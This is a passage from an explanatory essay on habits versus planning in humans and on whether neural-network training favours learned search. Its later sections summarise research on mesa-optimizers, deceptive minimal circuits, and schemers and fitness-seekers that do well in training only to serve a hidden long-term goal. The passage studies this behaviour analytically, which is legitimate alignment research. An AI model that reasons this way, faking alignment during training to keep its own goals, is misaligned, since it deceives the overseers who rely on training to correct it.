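This effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in people. When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one published experiment had produced it. In that experiment, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen. About half trained for one day and the rest for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group was more likely to keep pressing for the unwanted snack.

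de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, two of them with Tricomi's own task, and extra training didn't strengthen habits in any of them. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal they didn't need.

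Another kind of test reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward. A person with a strong habit should keep responding anyway. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test, too, failed to detect habits after long training.

Devaluation tests can also give false positives for habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that someone who still wants the supposedly devalued outcome will keep working for it and so appear to act from habit. A person may also fail the test because they are bad at pursuing goals. De Wit and colleagues think this may explain why people with compulsive disorders often do poorly, since results on the same tests don't vary with the amount of practice.

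Habits may be easier to see when people have little time to think. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) had people practise a sequence of actions, then gave them 600 milliseconds to respond. Models in which the habit grew stronger with repetition explained their choices better than models in which it did not. At least half of the participants also seemed to adjust the habit's influence according to whether it helped or hindered their current goal. This fits bounded optimality, because people with a few seconds to spare have less reason to rely on a habit that might be wrong.

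### The two-step task

Many experiments with people instead look at how they respond to an unusual event. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, in which a participant first chooses between two pictures, A and B. Picture A leads to the left screen 70% of the time and the right screen 30% of the time, while B does the reverse. On whichever screen appears, the participant chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant has to keep learning.

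Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the right screen by chance and wins. Someone who just repeats winning choices will choose A again, but someone who plans will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to that screen.

Researchers call the first strategy model-free. It keeps a score for each action and updates it after every reward:

new score = old score + α × (reward − old score)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the score changes. The score is a cached summary of past results that doesn't record how the action produced them. The second strategy, called model-based, uses a world model to predict what each action will lead to. If the best option on the left screen wins 40% of the time and the best on the right wins 70%, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61.

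People's choices usually show a mixture of the two strategies, but this is only indirect evidence about habits. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues doubt that the model-free strategy is the same thing as a habit, because it depends on reward and a habit may depend only on repetition. Choices that look planned may not be, either. Akam, Costa and Dayan showed in 2015 that a participant could imitate a planner by learning the rule "choose A when the left screen has recently given rewards, and B when the right one has". The participant can follow this rule without predicting anything.

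If planning uses limited mental resources, a distraction should make people plan less. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) found that people relied more on the model-free strategy while doing a demanding second task. But in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) found no such effect in people who had already practised the two-step task, and replicated this in a second study. Practice may therefore make planning itself easier, as well as replacing it with habits, but it is unclear whether these people planned more efficiently or had learned a rule like the one Akam and colleagues describe.

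### Do people plan more when it pays?

The original two-step task gives people little reason to plan. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated agents that ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based on 1,000 sets of drifting payoffs. Agents that planned more earned almost no more than those that planned less. The example above suggests one reason. The right screen's best option was 30 percentage points more likely to win than the left's, but choosing B over A raised the chance of winning by only 12 points, because neither picture leads reliably to either screen.

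Kool and colleagues then designed a version in which planning does increase earnings, and people planned more in it without being told to. A follow-up, *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), also varied the size of the rewards. People planned more when planning led to better choices, and larger rewards increased planning only in that case. People therefore seem to respond to how much planning will earn them, as a bounded-optimal agent should, and not just to the size of the rewards.

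Experience and task difficulty also affect how much people plan. In one experiment with 140 people, some practised with alternating starting points, which favour planning, while others mostly saw the same starting point repeated. The first group planned more in a later test. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019) found that people planned more as a task became more complex, but went back to the model-free strategy when they were also very uncertain about where their actions would lead.

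### Accuracy or time?

Theories differ on what the brain takes into account when it allocates control between the two systems. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that it gives control to whichever system should be more accurate at the time. A planner can do well with limited experience because one fact about the world can inform many decisions, whereas stored scores take many trials to become reliable. But a planner's errors build up as it looks further ahead, particularly if it cuts the search short. With enough training, the stored scores can become more reliable than the planner, and a habit takes over.

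Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, treat planning as flexible but slow. Their agent plans only when it expects the gain from a better choice to exceed the reward it could otherwise earn in that time. For example, if a rat gets a pellet every 10 seconds on average, it gives up a fifth of a pellet by planning for 2 seconds. This average rate of reward serves as the penalty per second in Russell and Subramanian's calculation.

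On this account, habits form once an agent is so sure which action is best that planning is unlikely to change its choice. If two actions remain equally good, their scores stay close, so planning stays useful even after long training. The model also explains why animals with two equally attractive options can remain sensitive to devaluation.

The theories differ about what would happen if planning became faster but no more accurate. Keramati's agent would plan more, while an agent that compared only accuracy would behave as before. Ngo's two accounts of values differ on a similar question, whether rules survive because they save computation or for some other reason. The experiments with larger rewards favour a calculation that includes the burden of planning, although that burden could be mental effort as well as time. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) describes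 a newer model that combines the two theories by including both uncertainty and the demands of planning in a single comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

The brain may not need to make such a comparison. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an influential older view in which practice strengthens the link between a situation and a response until it outweighs the animal's knowledge of the outcome. This process is simpler than calculating the value of planning, but it doesn't explain why people plan more when planning earns more reward.

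### When the habit is the shorter description

The theories so far explain habits by their accuracy or their speed. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, explain them by their brevity. Their theory, minimum description length control, gives an agent two policies. The control policy, π, decides what the agent does, and the default policy, π₀, is a simpler approximation of it. Training tries to maximise

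expected reward − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy. L(π | π₀) is the number of extra bits needed to specify what the agent does once the default is known. The weight λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to save one bit. The objective therefore favors an agent that has a simple default and departs from it only when doing so earns enough reward to offset the extra bits.

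They built such an agent from two recurrent networks, which are neural networks that carry information from one step to the next. The networks are the same size and receive the same inputs. The control network learns to earn reward but is penalized for departing from the default network's behavior. The default network learns to imitate the control network, but training adds noise to its weights, which limits the detail it stores. The design doesn't assign the role of habit system to either network.

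In one experiment, the agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid with four rooms. At the start of each of 30,000 training trips, a cue indicated the goal, which was in the top left corner 90% of the time and in the bottom right corner otherwise. The complete agent learned to reach either one. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent ignored the cue and always headed for the top left. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, the 2024 version of the paper, compares this to patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, who often set off for a familiar place when asked to find a new one.

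Counting bits in a cell where the two goals require different moves shows why the default is better off ignoring the cue. Without the cue, the best the default can do is give the usual move a probability of 90%. Specifying the actual move then takes about 0.15 bits on a usual trip and 3.3 bits on an unusual one, or 0.47 bits on average. If the goals were equally common, it would take 1 bit. So the rarer the second goal is, the less the default gains from using the cue.

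This reverses the contrast between short goals and fast rules, since the habit is now both the quicker response and the shorter description. It is shorter because Moskovitz and colleagues measure the policy rather than the shortest program that could generate it. When the grid robot's policies are written as tables, following one fixed table looks far simpler than pursuing whichever of 100 exits is in use. But the planner that handles all 100 exits is only about a quarter longer than that one table. Separate tables exaggerate the difference, because a network can share information between goals, but they still show why it matters what is measured.

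The experiment therefore doesn't show that pressure to shorten a whole agent would favour habits. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that one could also compress an agent's knowledge of what its actions lead to, which a planner needs. They also use the amount of information in the default network's weights as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and the two may differ. The navigation result also doesn't show whether the control network searches. It may have learned a larger set of rules that depend on the cue.

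The theory does explain several other findings. When the agent learned to press a lever for reward, longer training made it slower to stop once pressing no longer brought reward, because the default had come to favour pressing and the agent was penalised for departing from it. The agent could also imitate both strategies in the two-step task. With some settings the control network was model-based and the default was model-free, but most settings gave a mixture of the two, as in people.

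A simple default also helped the agent learn. In another test on the grid, it first practised reaching goals on alternate squares, like the dark squares of a chessboard, and then had to reach goals on the others. It found the shortest routes to the new goals after fewer trials than a similar agent that wasn't pressured to keep its default simple. A short habit can be useful even if the agent has plenty of time and memory, because it preserves what many tasks have in common.

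### Policy compression

A related theory, policy compression, measures how much an agent's actions depend on its situation. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) defines policy complexity as the mutual information between situations and actions, which is the average number of bits of information the situation provides about the action. If someone always presses the same key, policy complexity is zero. If three equally common pictures each call for a different key, a perfect policy has a complexity of about 1.58 bits. If two of the pictures share a key, the complexity falls to about 0.92 bits.

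For an agent with limited capacity, the best probability of taking action a in situation s is proportional to

P(a) × exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected reward for the action in that situation, and P(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall. A high β makes the choice depend mainly on reward. As β falls towards zero, the agent increasingly does whatever it usually does, regardless of the situation.

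Lai and Gershman tested this on 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each picture. In one task, two pictures each had two keys that always gave a reward, and one of these keys also gave a reward for all the other pictures. People preferred this shared key, although the other key was rewarded just as often. In another task, when the time limit was cut from 2 seconds to 1, people's policies became less complex and earned less reward. People also pressed the generally useful key more often for the one picture where it was wrong.

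The time limit matters because the theory links complexity to speed. If the brain turns a situation into an action by reading a code at a constant number of bits per second, a simpler policy takes less time to read. Policies with shorter descriptions are then also faster to execute, as in minimum description length control, but they respond less accurately to the situation.

But the two theories measure different things. If the grid robot's table uses each of the four moves equally often, its policy complexity is 2 bits per decision, whether the moves follow a simple pattern or a random one. The table's description length could be a few dozen bits for the simple pattern and about 2,000 for the random one. Policy compression therefore predicts that people will ignore some differences between situations, but not that they will replace many separate responses with one short principle.

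Everyday decisions also involve many more than three actions. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) extends the theory to agents that consider only some of the available actions. If an agent considers N actions, its policy complexity can't exceed log N bits, so an agent with little capacity loses less by considering only a few. In the paper's experiment, people adjusted both the number of actions they considered and the complexity of their policies to suit the task, and did nearly as well as possible within these limits. Considering fewer actions would also help a planner by reducing the branching factor.

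### Moral judgement

Fiery Cushman, who also worked on the two-step experiments, applied the distinction between model-free and model-based learning to morality in 2013. On his account, people judge an act partly by the value they have learned to attach to it from past experience, and partly by the outcomes they expect from it. Pushing someone has usually led to harm and punishment, so it feels wrong even when it would save five people from a runaway tram. Pulling a lever to save them feels less wrong because it has no such history. Miller and colleagues cite this account as one of several attempts to apply the distinction outside simple reward tasks.

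The aversion to pushing would then be a cached value, much like the learned principles that Hare assigned to the intuitive level of moral thought. This would also explain why people still feel the aversion in an imaginary case where they know that pushing would save more lives.

If judging by outcomes takes more mental effort, distracting people should make them do it less. In 2008, Joshua Greene and colleagues found that a demanding second task slowed judgements in favour of saving the most lives but not judgements against it. However, the task didn't make people less likely to favour saving the most lives. Bago and De Neys challenged the effort explanation more strongly in 2019. They asked people for a first answer under time pressure and mental load, then let them reconsider. Most of those who finally chose to save the most lives had already chosen this in their first answer.

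These dilemmas may be a poor test of how much computation it takes to choose by outcomes, because the experimenter tells people exactly what each action will lead to. If one action kills one person and the other kills five, they only have to compare two numbers.

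## What do theories of training predict?

Training can make a neural network good at a task in two ways. It can tune the network's responses to suit each situation, or it can produce a network that searches for good actions when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of how training might divide the work between tuning and search.

They measure the work in bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of policies still in the running. Picking the best of 1,024 policies takes 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. They hypothesise that guaranteeing a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits, whether training supplies them or the network does. The model has four quantities:

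- N is the number of different situations the network has to handle, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the total selection that training applies, in bits. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the selection that the network applies in each situation by searching when it runs.
- f(x) is the part of P that training uses up in producing a network that can search this well.

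Training then has P − f(x) bits left for tuning responses directly. It has to spread them over all N situations, so each situation gets (P − f(x)) / N. The network's own search adds the full x bits every time, because the network only has to deal with the situation it is in. The total for each situation is therefore

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training produces whichever x makes this total largest, as long as f(x) is no more than P.

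The function f is unspecified, so we need to choose one to get numbers. Suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². Each small increase in x then takes about 2x bits from tuning per extra bit of search, or 2x / N bits per situation. More search is worthwhile until that loss reaches 1 bit, at x = N / 2. So x is 1 with two situations and 50 with a hundred. Above 200 situations, training puts all 10,000 bits into search and x stays at 100.

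| Situations (N) | Best x | Total bits per situation | Total without search | Total with x capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 | 5,000.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 29.6 |

With two situations, search adds half a bit to 5,000 bits, so a network that only reacts does almost as well as one that searches. With 1,000 situations, the network that only reacts gets a tenth as many bits as the one that searches. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Plants depend on responses that evolution has tuned directly, and these have to be simple because evolution's selection is spread over many environments. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the selecting themselves, based on what they see at the time.

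The last column of the table accounts for a network's limited computing power, which puts a ceiling on x. A blind search, which tries policies at random, needs about 2^x trials to achieve x bits of selection, so 20 bits take about a million trials and 50 bits take about 10^15. With 100 situations, capping x at 20 lowers the total only from 125 to 116 and cuts the number of trials by a factor of about a billion. Doubling the trials allowed under that cap would raise the total by only 0.59 bits. A tight limit on running time may therefore do little harm in a moderately varied world, but with 1,000 situations the same cap lowers the total from 100 to 29.6.

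A search can use a problem's structure instead of trying options blindly. The grid robot's marking program can find a best route of 50 moves among 4^50 possible sequences in 4,096 steps, which is up to 100 bits of selection. For problems with that kind of structure, the upper limit on x is much higher than one would estimate from the number of trials.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumptions favour search. Real situations rarely need completely different policies. A rule such as "step towards the exit's row" works on every empty grid, so training can tune it once and the network can use it everywhere. The model also assumes that training can find the best x. Most training methods improve a network by small changes, each of which has to help or at least do little harm. A partly built planner may earn no more reward than no planner, so training could leave the network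 with its rules even though a complete planner would do better.

### Penalties on length and time

The formula has no penalty on description length or running time, which Hubinger and colleagues treat separately. In their account, a network that searches does some of the work that training would otherwise do. A penalty on length encourages this, because a search procedure is a compressed version of all the policies it can find. A penalty on running time favours working out useful responses during training and storing them in the network. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesize that length penalties favour mesa-optimizers and time penalties disfavour them.

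They also offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. This is much stronger than the hypothesis, which covers only the direction of each penalty's effect. If the conjecture is true, a severe enough penalty on computation would rule out search altogether.

Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favour mesa-optimizers because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them has longer to finish a search, which weakens the penalty on time. Building in a search procedure by hand, as AlphaGo's designers did, should have the opposite effect because the network then has less to gain from learning its own.

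### Can the smallest circuit contain a planner?

The conjecture grew out of a question that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 in *Open question*. Suppose a program predicts someone's behaviour well only because it has some other goal and has worked out that programs that predict badly get discarded. It has to work out the answer to "should I predict well?" A smaller circuit could omit that reasoning and have the answer "yes" built in. So the smallest circuit that makes good predictions shouldn't contain such a program.

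Christiano's question is narrower than the conjecture because it concerns only programs that treat their task as a means to something else, not planners whose goal is the task itself. Even so, the intuition is hard to prove. The superfluous reasoning may be so entangled with the useful reasoning that no efficient method could separate them, so a proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it. Christiano also thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because nearly all realistic learning involves a strong simplicity prior.

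In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit could contain such a program after all. His argument uses tasks such as classifying an image given some labelled examples. The fastest way we know to do this is machine learning, which uses the examples to find a good program and then runs it. The smallest circuit that can handle a great many of these tasks might do the same, because a learning procedure, unlike a table of answers, doesn't grow with every task. Every part of that circuit would be needed, but the program it finds for one of the tasks might pursue a goal of its own.

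Hubinger also gives a formal proof, but a commenter noticed that it doesn't rely on the circuit performing search or on anything specific to deception. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, those tasks can be used to build a single environment whose smallest circuit also misbehaves. The argument therefore depends on whether there are tasks for which the smallest circuit learns.

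Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted it. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly. But the smallest circuit is the smallest one that exists, whether or not anyone could find it, so Shah saw no reason it wouldn't have the best policy hard-coded. If there are several tasks, it could check which one it is facing and run the stored policy for that one. The intuition that the smallest circuit would leave out deceptive reasoning should also imply that it would leave out the search and keep only its result.

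Hubinger replied that a circuit's size includes the answers it stores, so a large table would lose to a smaller circuit. The example was finding the lowest point of a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. For a big enough collection of these functions, it is hard to see what would beat following the slope downhill. Shah accepted that a plain table wouldn't be best there, but still expected the best circuit to combine very good problem-specific heuristics. The theorem by Allender and colleagues doesn't settle this, because the smallest circuit that does well in their worlds could be a search, a table or something in between.

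If the smallest circuit does learn, the fastest search still doesn't necessarily find the fastest program. Suppose a circuit has to find a program for a new task and run it once. It can find a program that takes 1,000 steps after 10,000 steps of searching, or one that takes 100 steps after a million. The first option takes 11,000 steps in total and the second 1,000,100, so the quickest overall solution runs the slower program. The longer search takes fewer steps overall only if the circuit reuses the program many times. With 10,000 uses, the first option takes about 10 million steps and the second about 2 million.

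Levin's search procedure selects the program with the lowest |p| + log t, so a program can be a thousand times slower than its rival and still win by being 10 bits shorter. A harsh penalty on the running time of the outer program, which runs the search, can therefore become a mild, logarithmic penalty on the program it selects. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves it open. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* predicts from this argument that, with sufficiently varied tasks and large models, simplicity priors and speed priors would both select programs that learn.

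### A distant goal and ten steps of reasoning

Arguments about smallest circuits describe an extreme that no real training process reaches. Carlsmith instead tried to make rough numerical estimates for a realistic network, comparing a model that values doing well in training for its own sake with a schemer, which does well in training as a means to a distant goal. The schemer's goal can be simpler, but the schemer has to reason from that goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training.

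Suppose the network has 1,000 layers and can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the reasoning takes ten steps and must finish before the network starts on its task, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith had estimated that a simpler goal would save at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of computation used is a thousand times larger than the share of parameters saved. If a goal is only a 50-parameter pointer to a concept the network already has, the ratio is about 20 million. Carlsmith guesses that training would favour the model without the extra reasoning.

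These percentages measure different things, so the comparison is valid only if losing 1% of a network's steps does about as much damage as losing 1% of its parameters. Carlsmith invites others to estimate how the two losses actually compare. A ratio of a thousand leaves some room for error, but errors in two of the other assumptions could eliminate it.

One assumption is that the network does nothing else while it reasons. A layer carries out a huge number of operations in parallel. If the ten steps occupied a thousandth of each layer while the rest of the layer worked on the task, they would use 0.0001% of the total computation, the same as the upper estimate for the goal. The other assumption is that the network has no memory. A model that reached its conclusion once and reused it on the next 1,000 inputs would also average 0.0001%. Carlsmith mentions both possibilities, though storing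 the conclusion would use up some of the space that the simpler goal saved.

The ten steps cover only the decision to do well. The schemer would also have to keep checking whether the time had come to act on its real goal. All this reasoning needs weights, so it adds to the model's description length as well as its running time. It may therefore be wrong to describe schemers as simple but slow.

Training would also have to be sensitive enough for a difference of 0.1% to matter. Carlsmith thinks other factors could easily outweigh both effects, such as how much room developers give a model for written notes or how early they stop training. I put more weight on this caveat than on the ratio, which changes by orders of magnitude depending on assumptions nobody can yet check.

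### Does training penalise slowness at all?

Training could disfavour extra reasoning either because it lowers the reward a network earns or because training has a built-in bias towards quick solutions, even when the reward is the same. Carlsmith leaves both possibilities open, but the second is hard to reconcile with how an ordinary feedforward network runs. Such a network passes every input through all its layers, so one that has computed its answer by layer 300 takes as long as one that needs all 1,000.

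In a network like this, slow reasoning lowers reward only if it displaces computation that would have raised it more. If Carlsmith's imagined task needs 9,000 of the 10,000 steps, ten steps of scheming don't affect reward, though they may reduce it slightly if the task needs every step. Speed then matters as one of many influences on performance, and there is no separate speed prior to weigh against simplicity.

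On this view, training a network of fixed depth amounts to applying a simplicity prior with something close to the hard cap on running time described earlier. Suppose a network solves the grid by marking cells outwards from the exit, one ring per layer. With 50 layers, it can plan for exits up to 50 moves away. For more distant exits, it needs stored rules or a better method, however strongly training favours short programs.

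Raising the cap on computation should then produce more planning. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger expects something similar of larger models, because they have more computation available and so can use simpler algorithms. The cap isn't completely independent of description length, though, because a deeper search also needs more parameters unless the layers share weights.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Ivan Vendrov, 2022) accepts the cap but questions the simplicity prior underneath it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Vendrov thinks people expect it to produce planners because they have human programmers in mind. Programmers like short programs because their time is worth more than the computer's, and with no limit on computation, the shortest program is usually some kind of search.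 An extreme case is bogosort, a very short but extremely slow program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order.

Gradient descent looks for the weights that perform best within a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. Search uses some of that computation, which could instead have supported a better set of learned responses. Vendrov argues that gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions nearly enough to outweigh this disadvantage, if it favours them at all, and so expects trained networks to look more like a mass of heuristics. The exceptions would be tasks such as randomly generated mazes, which have no shortcuts to learn. A network loses little or nothing by searching in these tasks, so even a weak preference for simplicity could be enough to favour search.

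Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov uses it to mean evaluating a large number of candidates before choosing one. John Wentworth, whose writing the post criticises, replies that good general-purpose search relies very little on this. People solving a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and may look closely at only a few dozen options. Vendrov agrees that people work this way but wouldn't call it search. A network that compares a few well-chosen options by predicting their results is still planning, and it might stay well within a fixed limit on computation. So the argument about computation is a good reason to doubt that networks learn brute-force search, but a weaker reason to doubt that they pursue outcome goals.

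*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) reduces the issue to whether a network does better to store a useful fact or to work it out again each time. A chess program that searches without guidance is short but slow, and adding a learned sense of which moves look promising makes it longer but faster. The post suggests that storing is usually better, because working a fact out by search means considering several wrong candidates first. That seems right when computation steps are limited. But when a network has layers to spare, working the fact out again adds no running time, while storing it still takes up weights.

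The same post attributes the pressure for speed mainly to developers' limited computation. Doubling the steps a network takes on each example halves the number of examples it can train on. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the cap on steps low, even though training doesn't reward a network for finishing early. The post adds that this pressure may disappear if a network has a memory that lasts from one task to the next, since it can then do a long computation once and use the result in everything it does afterwards.

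Developers could also penalize slowness directly by deducting a fixed amount of reward for every line of reasoning a model writes before it answers. Planning would then survive only where it raised the reward for the answer by more than the deduction. This pressure would still act through reward, but the reward would depend on time as well as success.

### When different motives earn the same reward

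If speed matters only through reward, then theories of training have to explain what happens when very different motives lead to the same reward. Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, starts from that problem. A motive influences how a model behaves in training, that behavior affects its reward, and the reward affects which motives still influence the model once people are using it. Mallen draws these links as a causal graph and looks for motives whose effects in training cause them to persist.

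Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later article by Mallen, describes three families of motives that could all do about as well as possible in training. Take a model trained to write programs that pass a set of tests. It might be what Mallen calls a fitness-seeker, which simply wants a high score or to go on being used. It might be a schemer, which wants the score to serve some long-term goal. Or it might be a "kludge" of narrower drives, say for tidy code, passing tests and pleased users, which together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour. A kludge is the closest of the three to a set of rules, although some of its drives may be small outcome goals.

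All three behave in nearly the same way during training, so reward can't select between them. In Mallen's model, the outcome then depends on "implicit priors", one of which is simplicity. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies in every context. Mallen suggests that training may strengthen such a goal because it is useful in more circumstances, or because regularisation discourages needlessly complicated solutions.

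The first reason resembles the arithmetic in the 2019 model. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a drive that helps with only one kind gets a hundredth of the training, while a goal that helps with every kind gets all of it. But the goal can benefit only from tasks where it affects what the model does. If a narrow drive already produces the right action, the reward strengthens that drive and may not strengthen the broad goal. The order in which the motives form could therefore have a lasting effect, much as in Ngo's account of conservatism.

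Mallen treats extra reasoning differently from Carlsmith. A schemer needs something like the instruction "seek a high score only while this serves the long-term goal". The exception never comes up in training, so this part of the model goes unused. Mallen thinks it might gradually disappear, if it ever developed, and leave a model that simply seeks a high score. For this argument to work, the reasoning has to be unnecessary, but it doesn't have to be slow. Something other than reward must also remove it, such as a penalty on large weights, because two models that act identically get the same reward.

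Running time limits which goals are workable. For instance, a model could care only about the reward that follows from its current action, and not about the rest of the task. Redwood Research notes that the model wouldn't have to reason about this before every action, because it could cache most of the answers. It only has to behave as though it wanted that reward. Mallen still finds such a goal somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token (a word or part of a word), because the model then has so little computation for each one.

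Simplicity therefore matters in the behavioral selection model, but the model does not predict that one goal will replace the rest. A kludge of separate drives can survive if it earns as much reward as a single goal, and the case against it depends on how many drives it would need to cover everything in training. Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and expects real systems to have a mixture of motives, with blurry boundaries between kinds.

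## Does training favour short solutions, shallow ones or neither?

In Mallen's model, when several motives earn the same reward, simplicity can determine which one prevails. Nobody can yet measure how simple a motive is, but researchers can train small networks on tasks that have several correct solutions and see which one the networks learn. Most of these tasks involve classification or arithmetic, so the results show whether training favours general procedures over stored cases. Because a general procedure can itself be a rule, these results are only indirect evidence about whether networks learn outcome goals.

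### Random networks and simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measures the bias that networks have before training. The researchers studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination of inputs, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. They scored each function's complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives low scores to strings with many repeated patterns.

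Simple functions came up repeatedly in 100 million samples, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability, much as in the Solomonoff prior. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the effects cancel and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

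This balance is sensitive to small changes in the exponent. If each extra bit multiplied a function's probability by 2^(−0.9) instead of 2^(−1), functions 100 bits more complex would be 2^10, or about 1,000, times more likely as a group.

Mingard and colleagues found that the bias toward simple functions can depend on how widely a network's random weights vary. In networks that use tanh as their activation function, the fixed formula each unit applies to its input, the bias weakened when the researchers raised the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that random draws now mostly produced them.

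They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. The networks with the stronger bias did much better than the others when the correct function was simple, but neither kind did well when it was very complex.

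Most of this bias comes from the network's design and initial weights, and it persists through training. The researchers closely predicted the results of 1,000 training runs by combining the probabilities from random sampling with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. They saw similar patterns in networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs, but couldn't do the full calculation for these networks. They think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from further biases that training introduces.

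Like a prior over strings, this bias applies only to a network's behaviour, so it can't favour the map robot over the table robot. Every sampled network had the same number of layers, so the results can't reveal a preference for quick solutions.

How simple a policy appears also depends on the compressor used to measure it. A compressor that detects only repeated patterns might shorten the grid robot's move table barely more than a random one, even though a short planner can produce it. A network biased towards policies that this compressor can shorten could then favour "always step right" over the robot's policy.

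### Which kind of simplicity?

Sterkenburg, who holds that every predictor favours short descriptions in some language, finds the match with Lempel-Ziv compression interesting and possibly significant, but sees no reason to treat it as a match with a universal simplicity prior. On this view, the finding is a starting point for working out which kinds of data suit the bias.

This limits what we can conclude from the measurement, but the measurement is still informative. Lempel-Ziv compression wasn't invented to describe neural networks, and the networks could easily have failed to match either it or the other standard measures of complexity, which gave similar results.

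Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for data that the bias doesn't suit. Most networks use ReLU or a smooth variant of it as their activation function. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers instead used a program to design an activation function for each task. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's accuracy on examples it hadn't trained on.

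For classifying images, the new activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the program started from ReLU, it arrived at something very like GeLU, a popular smooth variant. But when networks had to predict a digit's value on a continuous scale, the new functions improved accuracy, and the better networks computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tables, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which classify examples by applying a series of simple tests. Networks with the new activation functions did about as well as the trees.

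Teney and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks struggle with tabular data because a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can completely change the right answer. They measure complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two examples, so "simple" here means smooth. A function can have a short description without being smooth. For instance, a rule that checks whether a string contains an odd number of ones fits on one line, but changing any single bit reverses the answer.

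Outcome goals can have the same property. Closing one door on the grid may reverse the best direction to move from many cells, even though the goal and the planning program stay the same. A bias towards smooth functions could therefore disfavour a policy that follows from a goal with a short description.

### Simple rules come first

Training can also favour simple solutions temporarily, by finding them earlier. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, edited pictures so that the range of values at each pixel matched a different class of picture. A picture of a dog edited to match goldfish gets reddish fur but still looks like a dog. Between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, image classifiers tended to classify these edited pictures as the class their pixel values matched. The effect peaked at around 512 steps and then faded as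 the networks learned more complicated patterns.

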